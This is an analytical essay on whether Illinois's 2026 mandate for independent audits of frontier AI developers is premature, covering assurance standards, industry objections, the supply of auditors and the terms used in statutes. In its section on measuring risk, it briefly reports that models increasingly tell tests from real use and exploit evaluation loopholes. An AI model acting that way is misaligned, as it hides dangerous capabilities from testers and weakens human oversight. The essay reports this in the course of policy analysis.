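# Are mandatory frontier AI audits premature before audit standards mature?

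## What a frontier AI audit is and what a mature standard would settle

A frontier AI audit is an independent outside examination of a company that builds the most capable AI models. The auditor uses non-public information to check the company's safety and security claims and practices. A 2026 Illinois law requires the largest developers to be audited every year, although there is no agreed way to conduct these audits.

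*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022), the accounting profession's international standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial results, lists conditions that must hold before an auditor accepts a job, including a suitable subject, suitable benchmarks and a reasonable prospect of evidence. If a condition isn't met and can't be fixed, the auditor must decline the job unless a law requires it. In that case the auditor may go ahead, but may not state in the report that the work followed the standard. A legislature can therefore require audits early, but the reports would lack the profession's backing. The dispute is over whether early audits are worth having without that backing, and whether frontier AI fails the conditions in the first place.

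### Frontier models, developers and frameworks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but lawmakers and researchers define the category differently. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the bill as it stood before final passage) covers a model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) instead include any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They argue that capability bears more directly on risk than computing power or spending does. A computing threshold is simple to apply but becomes outdated. A performance threshold moves with the field, but someone has to rank the models.

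A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model. Its frontier AI framework sets out how it will assess, manage and reduce catastrophic risk. The Illinois text defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. Companies publish their frameworks under various titles, such as "preparedness framework" or "responsible scaling policy". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve of them.

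### The parts of an audit

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test, before releasing a new model, whether the model gives an untrained person meaningful help in making a biological weapon. A year later, an auditor arrives to check whether the developer kept that commitment.

A frontier AI audit examines the company's conduct before each release, not the danger of the model itself, which is much harder to examine.

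Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor judges that conduct. The promise is the obvious source, but it leaves gaps, such as whether a modest update counts as a new model and whether the testers must work on the final version or can use an earlier one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to proceed. The auditor can take the framework as it stands, turn it into a list of controls and check whether each is in place, or turn it into a set of processes and judge how well developed each one is. For the bioweapon promise, a list of controls might require a dated test plan, a test on the released version, and proof that the results reached the responsible executive before the decision.

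Homewood and colleagues set out layers of audit evidence, starting with published policies and organisation charts and moving on to internal reports, staff interviews, and finally code and monitoring systems. An organisation chart can show that the company has a testing team, but comparing test logs with the release date gives much stronger evidence of whether the test took place in time. Even with such records, staff may withhold what they know because they fear retaliation or want to protect their pay. Under ISAE 3000, evidence is expected to be more often persuasive than conclusive.

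The auditor must be independent of the company, and the report must serve someone other than the people responsible for the conduct being audited. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from a British accounting body, describes three parties: the auditor, the party responsible for the information, and the intended users. For the bioweapon promise, the users would include regulators and customers. Independence also extends to method, since under ISAE 3000 the auditor decides which procedures to run and how far to take them.

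The auditor concludes with a written opinion, worded to show a degree of confidence. With "reasonable assurance", the auditor has done enough work to state that the company ran the promised tests, though this is not a guarantee. With "limited assurance", the auditor has done less work and states only whether they found anything to suggest that the company did not run them. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for frontier AI, the AI Assurance Levels.

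### Criteria, audit standards and auditors

NetChoice (2026), a trade association that opposed the Illinois bill, objected that there are "no recognized auditing standards, certified auditors or established methodologies" for audits of frontier model safety. This objection combines several gaps that can exist independently.

If a framework commits a company only to considering biological risks "as appropriate", even a skilled auditor has no criteria to audit against. If the commitment is exact but one auditor accepts a signed memo as proof while another insists on the test logs, they lack a common audit standard. If nobody on the audit team can tell a serious test for bioweapon risks from a perfunctory one, the company has hired an auditor without the necessary expertise.

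The critics have a good deal of evidence on criteria. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 points adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34 percent and the median was 18 percent. The scores reflect both missing and vague commitments. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for significant actions such as pausing development. Vague descriptions of expectations do not count as criteria under ISAE 3000, but where suitable criteria exist for only some aspects of a subject, the auditor may examine those aspects alone. For example, an auditor could examine a firm promise about bioweapon tests and leave out a vague one in the same framework. The auditor may then need to make clear that the report does not cover the whole framework.

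One audit standard, ISAE 3000, already governs planning, evidence and reporting for a wide range of subjects, including compliance with a law. But the field lacks a recognised standard written for frontier AI, which might specify how many test logs to sample or when an auditor should rerun a test. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, call the standards for work between developers and outside assessors "nascent" and warn that auditing could decline into a checkbox exercise.

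The skills needed to audit frontier AI exist, but mostly in different firms. According to a comparison by Homewood and colleagues, the big accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had no record of compliance reviews when the comparison appeared. Joint teams could combine these skills, though it might become less clear who is accountable for the audit. ISAE 3000 lets an auditor rely on outside experts, but the lead auditor must know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. A team can be competent to audit before anyone has created a licence for the work.

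### What "mature" could mean

People who want to wait for mature standards rarely say how mature the standards must be. "Mature" could mean at least four things here, and each would require different things of criteria, audit standards and auditors.

| Meaning | Criteria | Audit standard | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written down | The promise names the test, the model version and the deadline | A published text covers what evidence to gather and how to report | Published rules set the training and experience an auditor needs |
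| Agreed | Developers, regulators and outside experts accept the same bioweapon test | Audit firms and regulators accept the same text | Regulators and customers accept the same credential |
| Repeatable | Different auditors reach the same verdict on the same facts | Different auditors gather comparable evidence for the same job | One qualified team does about as well as another |
| Tied to real outcomes | Models that pass do give less help to attackers | Audits under the text catch failures that looser audits miss | Companies with clean reports go on to have fewer serious failures |

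ISAE 3000 largely requires criteria to be repeatable, meaning that different practitioners who use them in similar circumstances should get reasonably consistent results. The criteria do not need general agreement and may come from a law, an expert body or a document written for a single engagement. The standard also does not require proof that the criteria predict real events. However, they must help the report's readers make decisions, and a reader worried about bioweapons may reasonably doubt that a test is relevant if its results do not predict real events.

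Even repeatability is hard to achieve in AI tests. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open-source models on five safety benchmarks, each a set of harmful requests with its own method of scoring the replies. Each model answered each request once, and all five methods scored that same answer, so any difference came from the scoring. On one set of requests, the unsafe rate was 97 percent under one method and about 12 percent under another. Rankings were more stable at the extremes, where the safest model stayed among the three safest throughout, but one model in the middle moved across nine positions. The sample included no leading proprietary model. Still, a promise to release only models with an unsafe rate below 20 percent cannot be audited unless it specifies the scoring method.

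Raters of documents also disagree, but for a reason that is easier to fix. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's framework 21 percent and Google DeepMind's 20, whereas another public scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues counted only written framework commitments, while other scorecards also covered safety research and model documentation. Agreement on criteria would presumably remove much of that gap.

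### Keeping a promise and promising enough

How mature an audit standard needs to be depends on the audit's purpose. A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what a law or its own framework requires. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework and safeguards would reduce risk enough if the developer followed them exactly.

A compliance audit of the bioweapon promise checks only whether the company ran the test on the right version before release. The company could pass with a weak test, or with a threshold for stopping a release set so high that no model would reach it. Anyone who read a clean report as proof that the model is safe would therefore have false assurance, meaning trust that the audit work does not justify. An adequacy assessment would have to establish how good the test was, how much help to a novice is too much, and whether a determined person could get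 around the safeguards.

Auditors checking compliance need precise promises from the company, access to records, and staff who can handle evidence, and they can borrow much of the method from other industries. Judging adequacy requires a valid measure of risk and a stated level of risk that the company, or society, will accept. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25 percent on defining that level, and the companies' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

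The two tasks can overlap. If a company promises "sufficient" safeguards against bioweapon misuse in its framework, the auditor must decide what is sufficient before judging whether the company kept its promise. A compliance audit is the easier task only when the promises are specific.

### Why AI risk is hard to measure

A test may not measure what its name suggests, even if its results are repeatable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, notes that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still cover too little of its subject. In a comparison of 56 benchmarks, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. A high accuracy score on BBQ may therefore reflect reasoning ability more than fairness.

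Safety tests also tend to be simpler than the situations that worry people. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68 percent of the benchmarks it reviewed relied on a single request and reply, but someone trying to make a weapon is unlikely to stop after one question. Testers also can't let a novice build a bioweapon to see whether the model helped, so every bioweapon test uses a substitute for the real act.

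The models add to the difficulty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Test results can also be inconclusive. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. An auditor who checked only whether such a company had kept a promise to test would have passed it without determining whether its measures were adequate.

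Future use is even harder to test for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is difficult to predict how people may use or misuse a system in different settings, and that there is little agreement on the key risks and how they might arise. A bioweapon test covers only the routes to harm that its designers thought of, and only the version of the model they tested. Developers then change the model and the software around it, which is why Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

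NetChoice argues that developers cannot follow audit standards that do not exist, or hire auditors for work that has no defined method. It wants any audit duty to take effect only after an independent study is complete and those standards and methods exist.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Show Your Work* (2026), replies that the Illinois mandate leaves time to prepare and will itself produce the expertise, standards and methods. It adds that the audit is modest, because it checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate.

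## The Illinois law of 2026 and the dispute over its audit clause

NetChoice and the NYU Stern centre disagree about section 10(d), the audit clause of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required frontier developers to publish safety plans. But as Dunne (2026) pointed out in a commentary two weeks after the signing, Illinois is the only US jurisdiction that requires AI companies to have an independent party audit their safety practices.

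The bill passed both chambers within a week. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a log of its progress, lists four Senate floor amendments, the first filed by Senator Mary Edly-Allen on 11 May. The Senate adopted all four on 21 May and passed the bill that day by 52 votes to 5. The House passed it unchanged on 27 May by 110 to 0. The trade groups' letters against the audit clause are all dated after the Senate vote.

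### What the auditor examines

Only a "large frontier developer" needs an auditor. The text that the Illinois General Assembly enacted defines this as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents.

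Jeremy Kudon, who heads a startup coalition called the American Innovators Network, objected that audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers, according to a Capitol News Illinois report carried by the newspaper publisher CNHI. A company without lawyers is unlikely to reach the $500 million revenue threshold. Kudon's other point, that more companies will cross the threshold as the industry grows, is stronger.

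The audit tests compliance with section 10 of the Act. From 1 January 2028, that section requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, among them its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its security against theft of unreleased models, and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must also:

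- review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model
- send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

This is somewhat broader than the check of a developer's own framework that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes. Suppose the company that promised a bioweapon test runs it on time and on the right version, then announces that the model gives novices no meaningful help, although its internal results indicate that it does. The company has kept its promise about testing, but its announcement may breach section 10, and the auditor would have to consider that.

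The audit also covers only part of the Act, although the Illinois Senate Democrats described the audits as assessing compliance with the law. It does not directly cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, in section 15, or the whistleblower protections, in section 20. An auditor would assess incident reporting only indirectly, through the company's commitments in its framework about what to do when something goes wrong.

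### The terms of section 10(d)

A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Act does not set a deadline for the first report or the period it must cover. Since the framework duty begins on the same day as the audit duty, an auditor who started work that day would have almost no record of compliance to examine. A developer could plausibly hire its auditor during 2028 and receive the first report months later. Companies that qualify later would have less time to find an auditor, so one whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify in January 2029 and have about three months.

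The Act requires the auditor to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not define the phrase. It resembles the name of the US accounting profession's rules for financial audits, which date from the 1940s and were not written for AI safety commitments. Much of the dispute is over whether general professional rules such as ISAE 3000 are enough, or whether the auditor needs accepted standards written specifically for frontier AI safety, which do not exist.

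The competence test is also loose. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could gain that experience by hiring safety researchers, while a new firm founded by excellent researchers might find it harder to demonstrate. The clause does not expressly require any such expert to work on the audit itself, although a firm that left its experts out would struggle to show competence.

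To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars any fee that depends on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The clause does not mention interviews with staff or direct access to models, and it does not specify who decides what is necessary if the auditor and developer disagree. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying, note-taking and the removal of materials. These limits make sense when the documents describe bioweapon tests or security weaknesses, but an auditor who can't keep notes will have trouble showing others how they reached a conclusion.

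The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with section 10, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess in detail the company's internal controls, meaning the procedures and lines of authority that make staff follow its rules, and whether the senior people in charge have real power. The report must disclose the methods used, the kinds of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it to certify the results. The Act does not specify whether the auditor should give reasonable or limited assurance, so two signed reports could involve quite different amounts of work.

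The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days, with redactions allowed for reasons such as trade secrets and security. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### The trade groups' letters

Amy Bos, NetChoice's vice president of government affairs, presented its case to a House committee on 26 May and to Governor Pritzker on 2 June. In the veto request to the governor, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) argued that the lack of standards makes the audit clause impossible to comply with, so companies must either pay for an undefined exercise or risk penalties. Bos asked Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike section 10(d).

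Bos accepted that suitable auditors might eventually emerge, but objected that the bill creates no process for certifying them, writing an audit method or developing the standards it refers to. Bos also warned that the cost and uncertainty would drive investors and researchers to other states. Moving a laboratory out of Illinois would not obviously help, since the Act's separate filing duty applies to any large developer that deploys a frontier model in the state.

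In the earlier testimony, Bos also told the committee that an auditor could not judge compliance with a ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk", or with child-safety terms based on emotional distress, and that the audit would become "theater". The enacted text contains neither provision. The House made no amendments, so the bill before the committee did not contain them either. The veto request a week later omitted this argument. The worry about vague terms still applies to other parts of the Act, such as "substantially complied", but the testimony's main examples do not support it.

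The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, called the audit duty "premature". CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) warns of "process for process's sake", with inconsistent evaluations and heavy costs but little public benefit. CCIA wanted Illinois to study the matter first, citing Virginia and Connecticut as models. Before requiring audits, it said, the state should determine whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to ensure consistency and accountability, and whether a licensing or certification system is needed.

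The Act only partly answers these questions. Its drafters assumed that qualified auditors would be available and wrote a competence test for them. They referred to accepted standards without naming any. They relied on a signature, a published method and a ban on fees tied to results to hold auditors accountable. They did not create a licence, and no outside body has the job of comparing auditors' work. CCIA's concern about inconsistency is therefore well founded. Two competent auditors could disagree about "substantial" compliance without either breaking a rule.

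The Consumer Technology Association made a narrower claim about supply in CTA (2026). It told Edly-Allen that there was not yet "a sufficient market of qualified auditors" or a consensus on the standards they should follow, and it urged Illinois to wait for results from California and New York. A shortage would make audits slow and expensive, but not impossible. The large-developer threshold also limits demand for auditors, since few companies train models large enough to meet it. CTA described the duty as one to audit AI systems, but section 10(d) requires an audit of the developer's compliance, which calls for different skills.

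None of these letters mentions a developer that had tried and failed to find an auditor. Bos added that the veto request did not necessarily represent the views of NetChoice's members.

### Senator Curran's neighbour

The Senate Republican leader, John Curran, raised the question of auditors' qualifications at a committee hearing on 13 May, saying he saw nothing in the bill that "would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". According to CNHI, amendments in the following week clarified who may perform the audits, what they should include and how developers can protect proprietary information. They also moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the bill, had made recommendations or requests.

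Curran's neighbour would probably fail the competence test in the enacted version, unless the neighbour ran a firm that hires AI safety experts. But nobody has to approve an auditor before the work begins. If a developer hired someone unqualified, the state would most likely find out from the published report, and the Attorney General would then have to argue that the company had not obtained the audit the Act requires.

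TechNet, another industry group, was not satisfied. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee on 20 May that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails. Curran was more easily persuaded. He voted that day for the second amendment, which the committee recommended 13 to 0, according to the roll call in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026). He became a co-sponsor a week later. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026), a reprint of a Chicago Tribune report, quotes him calling the bill "a bold first step" and a work in progress.

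### The replies

The NYU Stern centre called the trade groups' argument weak, partly because of the time available. Nearly eighteen months separate the signing of the Act from the start of the audit duty, and the first reports may come later still. This is a fair answer to CTA's worry about a shortage, but a less complete one to NetChoice, because Bos had written that the objection was not about time. The Act gives nobody the task of writing a standard, so the eighteen months may pass without one.

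The centre's claim that the law will act as a catalyst for expertise, standards and methods addresses this gap. A legal duty creates paying customers, which gives audit firms a reason to hire specialists and agree on methods. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, and the centre offered no evidence from earlier mandates. Because developers hire the auditors, demand could equally produce cheap, undemanding audits if developers prefer them.

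A stronger reply is that a compliance audit need not settle how dangerous a model is. Akerman, a law firm, loosely compares this approach to federal securities law, since Illinois requires companies to disclose their practices and leaves the public to judge which models are good or bad. The NYU Stern centre concedes that the approach depends on companies making specific promises. It quotes one from an existing framework, "we may also solicit external expert input", as too vague to audit meaningfully. A company cannot break such a promise, so an auditor would find no deviation to report.

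The Act may encourage vague wording, because a developer can face a penalty for not following its own framework. A developer can also weaken a commitment if it publishes the change and a justification. The auditor would then audit against the new wording, though readers could see what the developer had removed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill and expected to be subject to it, which counts against Bos's claim that no regulated company could realistically meet the requirements. Their support is weaker evidence that good auditors exist. In the statement that Governing printed, Anthropic praised the bill for turning practices that leading companies already follow, such as publishing a framework and protecting whistleblowers, into a baseline, and did not mention audits by name. OpenAI stressed the prospect of a national standard built from similar state laws. Both companies could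 have been willing to accept the audit clause to get such a standard, and both can afford specialists that a smaller rival could not.

Some who welcomed the bill had the opposite worry to the trade groups. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that the requirements were modest for the technology involved, and asked whether they would lead to stronger rules or "get locked in as the long-term norm". The loose wording of section 10(d) offers some protection against lock-in, because the Act does not name a particular audit standard and auditors can adopt better methods without waiting for legislators to amend it. A precise standard in the statute would have answered NetChoice's objection but made lock-in more likely.

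### Who could do the work

The bill's main House sponsor, Daniel Didech, thought there were already enough candidate auditors. He pointed to a growing group of small specialist firms and to the large international accounting firms, according to The X Radio. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI Project, likewise said in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* that many people expected developers to be able to use Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC.

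Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) were more doubtful in their Chicago Tribune column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* They praised the law but wrote that it "describes a profession that does not exist". Both had a commercial interest in the question, having co-founded a company that sells AI governance and assurance. Like Homewood and colleagues, they saw a split in skills between accounting firms and evaluation labs. They thought the accounting firms could hire technical staff but had yet to build that expertise into a sound audit method.

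The column also questioned the independence of evaluation labs, noting that many have research relationships with the developers they would audit. Malackowski and Malackowski wrote that the statute forbids this arrangement, but this overstates the restriction. The Act bars a financial interest in the other party and expressly allows payment for services. It would exclude a lab that owned shares in a developer, but might not exclude one that had only tested the developer's models under contract. A reader could still reasonably wonder how freely such a lab would criticise a regular client.

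The authors did not think the missing profession was a flaw in the law. They compared the situation with the origins of Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator opened in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, and with the Chicago Board of Trade's system for grading grain. They describe a sequence in which a technology arrives, someone devises a way to measure it, and a profession then forms around the measurement. That sequence also gives the critics some support, because the grain inspectors had defined grades to inspect against, while an auditor in Illinois will often have only the developer's own wording.

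### Is compliance impossible?

Much of section 10 concerns dates, documents and decisions, which auditors in other industries routinely check. The table shows what an auditor could examine with existing methods and where the work would depend on judgement.

| Duty in section 10 | What an auditor could check now | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on the ten topics | Whether the document is public and addresses each topic | How much detail counts as describing an approach |
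| Follow the framework | Test logs, approval records and release dates, where the promise is specific | Promises such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" |
| Publish material changes within 30 days | Internal versions against the public one | Which changes are material |
| Publish a transparency report with each model | Release and publication dates, and whether the summaries match internal results | When a modified model needs a new report, unless the framework draws a clear line |
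| Send summaries of internal-use risk to the state | Dates sent, and the assessments behind the summaries | Whether the assessments looked for the right dangers |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Public claims against what staff knew at the time | The true level of risk, and whether an error was reasonable |

Internal controls fall in between. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the Act as requiring developers to show that their risk processes work as intended. An auditor can check whether the executive responsible for safety received the bioweapon results before release, had the authority to stop it and ever used that authority. Judging whether the controls as a whole are good enough requires a benchmark, which the Act does not supply.

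The audit largely does not cover whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. The framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before deployment, so the auditor can check that the review took place. Section 10(d) does not require the auditor to repeat the review or agree with its conclusion.

Bos's claim of impossibility therefore holds only on the strict reading of "generally accepted auditing standards". If the phrase means the general rules of professional audit work, a developer could hire an accounting firm with expert help and get a useful report on much of section 10. The developer would still face a legal risk, because it could not know in advance whether the Attorney General would accept the auditor's method. Official guidance could reduce that risk without a new law.

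### Preparation since July

The NYU Stern centre suggested that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. The agency had apparently not done so by early December 2026, and the Act does not require it to. The agency's tasks under the Act include receiving incident reports, collecting disclosure statements and fees from large developers starting in January 2027, and recommending any changes to the Act in annual reports. The first report is due on 1 January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.

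There is also little public evidence that audit firms have built a service for this law. KPMG (2026) updated a client alert in August to cover the Illinois law, but the alert does not show that the firm has a team ready to audit under it. KPMG also warns that state AI laws may face legal challenges or be overridden by federal policy. This gives firms a reason to hesitate, because a firm that trained staff for Illinois alone could lose its investment.

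Some of the missing groundwork may come from California. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an advocacy group's account from late October, reports that the state has passed bills to register AI auditors and develop standards for them. The Illinois Act would not make those standards binding in Illinois, but an auditor could cite them as evidence of competence or best practice.

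Federal rules could also replace the Illinois audit. Under section 17, a developer may instead comply with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The proposed FRONTIER Act would have to meet that requirement. Section 17 also requires the federal audits to cover the reporting of critical safety incidents, which the Illinois audit clause does not expressly include.

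## What statutes mean by audit, assessment, attestation and review

Accountants offer several kinds of outside check, and some depend far less than others on settled methods. Whether a mandate is premature therefore depends on which kind the law requires, but the trade groups' letters treat outside checks on AI developers as one thing, for which the field is either ready or not. Lawmakers also use the terms inconsistently. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require an "audit" of large developers, to check whether they kept their promises, and an "assessment" of the very largest, to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

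### Examination, review and agreed-upon procedures

American accountants mostly reserve the word "audit" for financial statements. To report on other subjects, such as data security, they follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). CAMICO's *Definitions of terms relevant to attestation engagements*, a glossary from an insurer of accounting firms, gives the AICPA's definitions of three services: examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's standards for examinations and reviews are based on the international standard ISAE 3000, which explains in detail what each involves.

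An examination gives reasonable assurance, which interviews alone cannot support. At this level, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to study the controls behind the company's information, evaluate their design and confirm by other means that the company has put them in place. An auditor who expects to rely on a control must also test whether it works. The auditor states the conclusion in positive form, such as "the company complied, in all material respects, with its testing commitment".

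A review gives limited assurance. The accountant may test fewer items than in an examination and rely more on interviews and on looking for odd patterns in the company's data. The conclusion takes a negative form, such as "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the company had failed to comply", and the report must state that this assurance is substantially lower than an examination would have given. The work must still be likely to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential", and an accountant who sees signs of a serious error must investigate until they can confirm it or conclude that it is unlikely.

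In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out a fixed list of checks and reports the findings without giving an opinion or conclusion. Under the definition CAMICO reproduces, the parties who will use the report agree on the list and take responsibility for whether the checks are sufficient. *AT Section 201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company auditors, also restricts the report to those parties. The AICPA has since issued a new standard for this service. The Journal of Accountancy describes it as one of several that give accountants more flexibility, so the restriction may not apply to every such report today.

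"Attestation" is the AICPA's name for all three services. In ISAE 3000, the word covers only cases where someone other than the auditor, usually the company, has first measured the subject against the criteria. If the auditor does the measuring, the work is a "direct engagement". Outside accounting, an attestation may be just a signed statement by a company officer. A statute that required an "attestation" without defining it could therefore produce anything from a full examination to a letter from the company itself.

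### What makes criteria suitable

A review is a lighter service than an examination, but both need suitable criteria. Under ISAE 3000, a subject that is unfit for reasonable assurance is also unfit for limited assurance. An auditor also may not turn an examination into a review because there is too little evidence. A legislature could ask for reviews to reduce costs or make better use of a small supply of auditors, but this would not help where the criteria are missing.

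ISAE 3000 lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. Applied to a developer's promise to test its models for help with bioweapons, they raise these questions:

- **Relevance:** would knowing whether the company kept the promise help a regulator or customer make a decision?
- **Completeness:** does the promise leave out something those readers would need, such as the result that would stop a release?
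- **Reliability:** would two auditors reach reasonably consistent verdicts on the same facts?
- **Neutrality:** did the company word the promise so that it could hardly fail?
- **Understandability:** can readers tell what the company promised?

Most complaints about vague frameworks concern reliability, which precise wording can fix. Completeness and neutrality are harder to secure because the audited company writes its own criteria. A promise to run a named test on a named date is easy to check, but a regulator could reasonably find it incomplete if it sets no threshold for stopping a release. ISAE 3000 also rules out specially written criteria that would make the report misleading to its readers. The risk of incomplete or biased criteria is a better argument for the critics than the absence of a recognised standard, but the trade groups don't make it in any of their letters.

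Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can presume that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. An auditor could rely on this presumption for the duties that the Illinois statute itself spells out, such as publishing changes within 30 days. The statute also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but the presumption probably does not extend to whatever wording a company chooses for its promises.

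ISAE 3000 does not cover agreed-upon procedures. The definition in CAMICO's glossary does not require the accountant to measure anything against a benchmark, so the list of checks has to be precise instead. For example, an accountant can compare the date on each test log with the release date even if nobody agrees on what a good bioweapon test looks like.

### The terms in the statutes

Few AI laws and bills use these accounting terms in their professional sense. The table compares seven terms from six laws and bills.

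| Term | Where it appears | What it covers | Who does the work | Nearest accounting service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit of compliance | Illinois, SB 315 | Whether a developer substantially complied with section 10 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Examination, though the Act names no level of assurance |
| Independent audit of compliance | FRONTIER Act | Whether a developer substantially complied with its own framework | A competent third party, on similar terms | Examination, again with no level named |
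| Assessment | FRONTIER Act | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate | A federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) | None |
| Bias audit | New York City, Local Law 144 | Whether a hiring tool affects groups defined by sex, race or ethnicity differently | An independent auditor, with no licence | Agreed-upon procedures |
| Third-party evaluator | California, SB 53 | Testing of a model's risks, which the developer must disclose | Any outsider the developer chooses to use | None |
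| Conformity assessment | EU AI Act | Whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements | Often the provider itself, sometimes an outside body | An examination at most, when an outsider does it |
| Covered AI audit | California, AB 1405 | Controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | From 2029, only a registered auditor | Depends on the law that requires the audit |

Illinois comes closest to requiring an examination, because its auditor must report "whether" the developer substantially complied. An auditor can answer that directly with an examination, but only weakly with a review, which concludes that "nothing came to our attention." A list of findings with no conclusion would not answer it. A developer could still argue that a review was enough, because the Act does not rule one out.

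The compliance audit clause in the FRONTIER Act copies much of the Illinois clause but drops the word "standards". Illinois requires work consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", while the federal bill refers to generally accepted "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". This avoids NetChoice's literal complaint that no such standards exist, but it gives the auditor no more guidance.

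The same bill defines an assessment as "a review" by a licensed body of whether a developer's precautions are adequate. To an accountant, a review involves less work than an examination, but the review in this bill is a much harder job than the compliance audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology, by contrast, uses "third-party assessment" as a general name for outside work that may involve assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying AI systems, so a campaigner who supports "assessment" may not mean the federal bill's version.

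Under the FRONTIER Act, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two competent assessors could disagree widely about the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon and about the value of the medical research it might speed up, so the test as it stands would probably fail the reliability requirement in ISAE 3000. The bill provides a way to improve the test by requiring applicants for a licence to submit their proposed benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for assessments. If the department's requirements were specific enough, assessors would have criteria from a public authority, although two licensed bodies could still use different benchmarks.

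The bill also requires the assessor to sign an "opinion" on whether the developer's planned corrections are adequate to "ensure" acceptable mitigation. An assessor's work can't support that word, because no assessor could ensure that an unreleased model will never contribute to a catastrophe.

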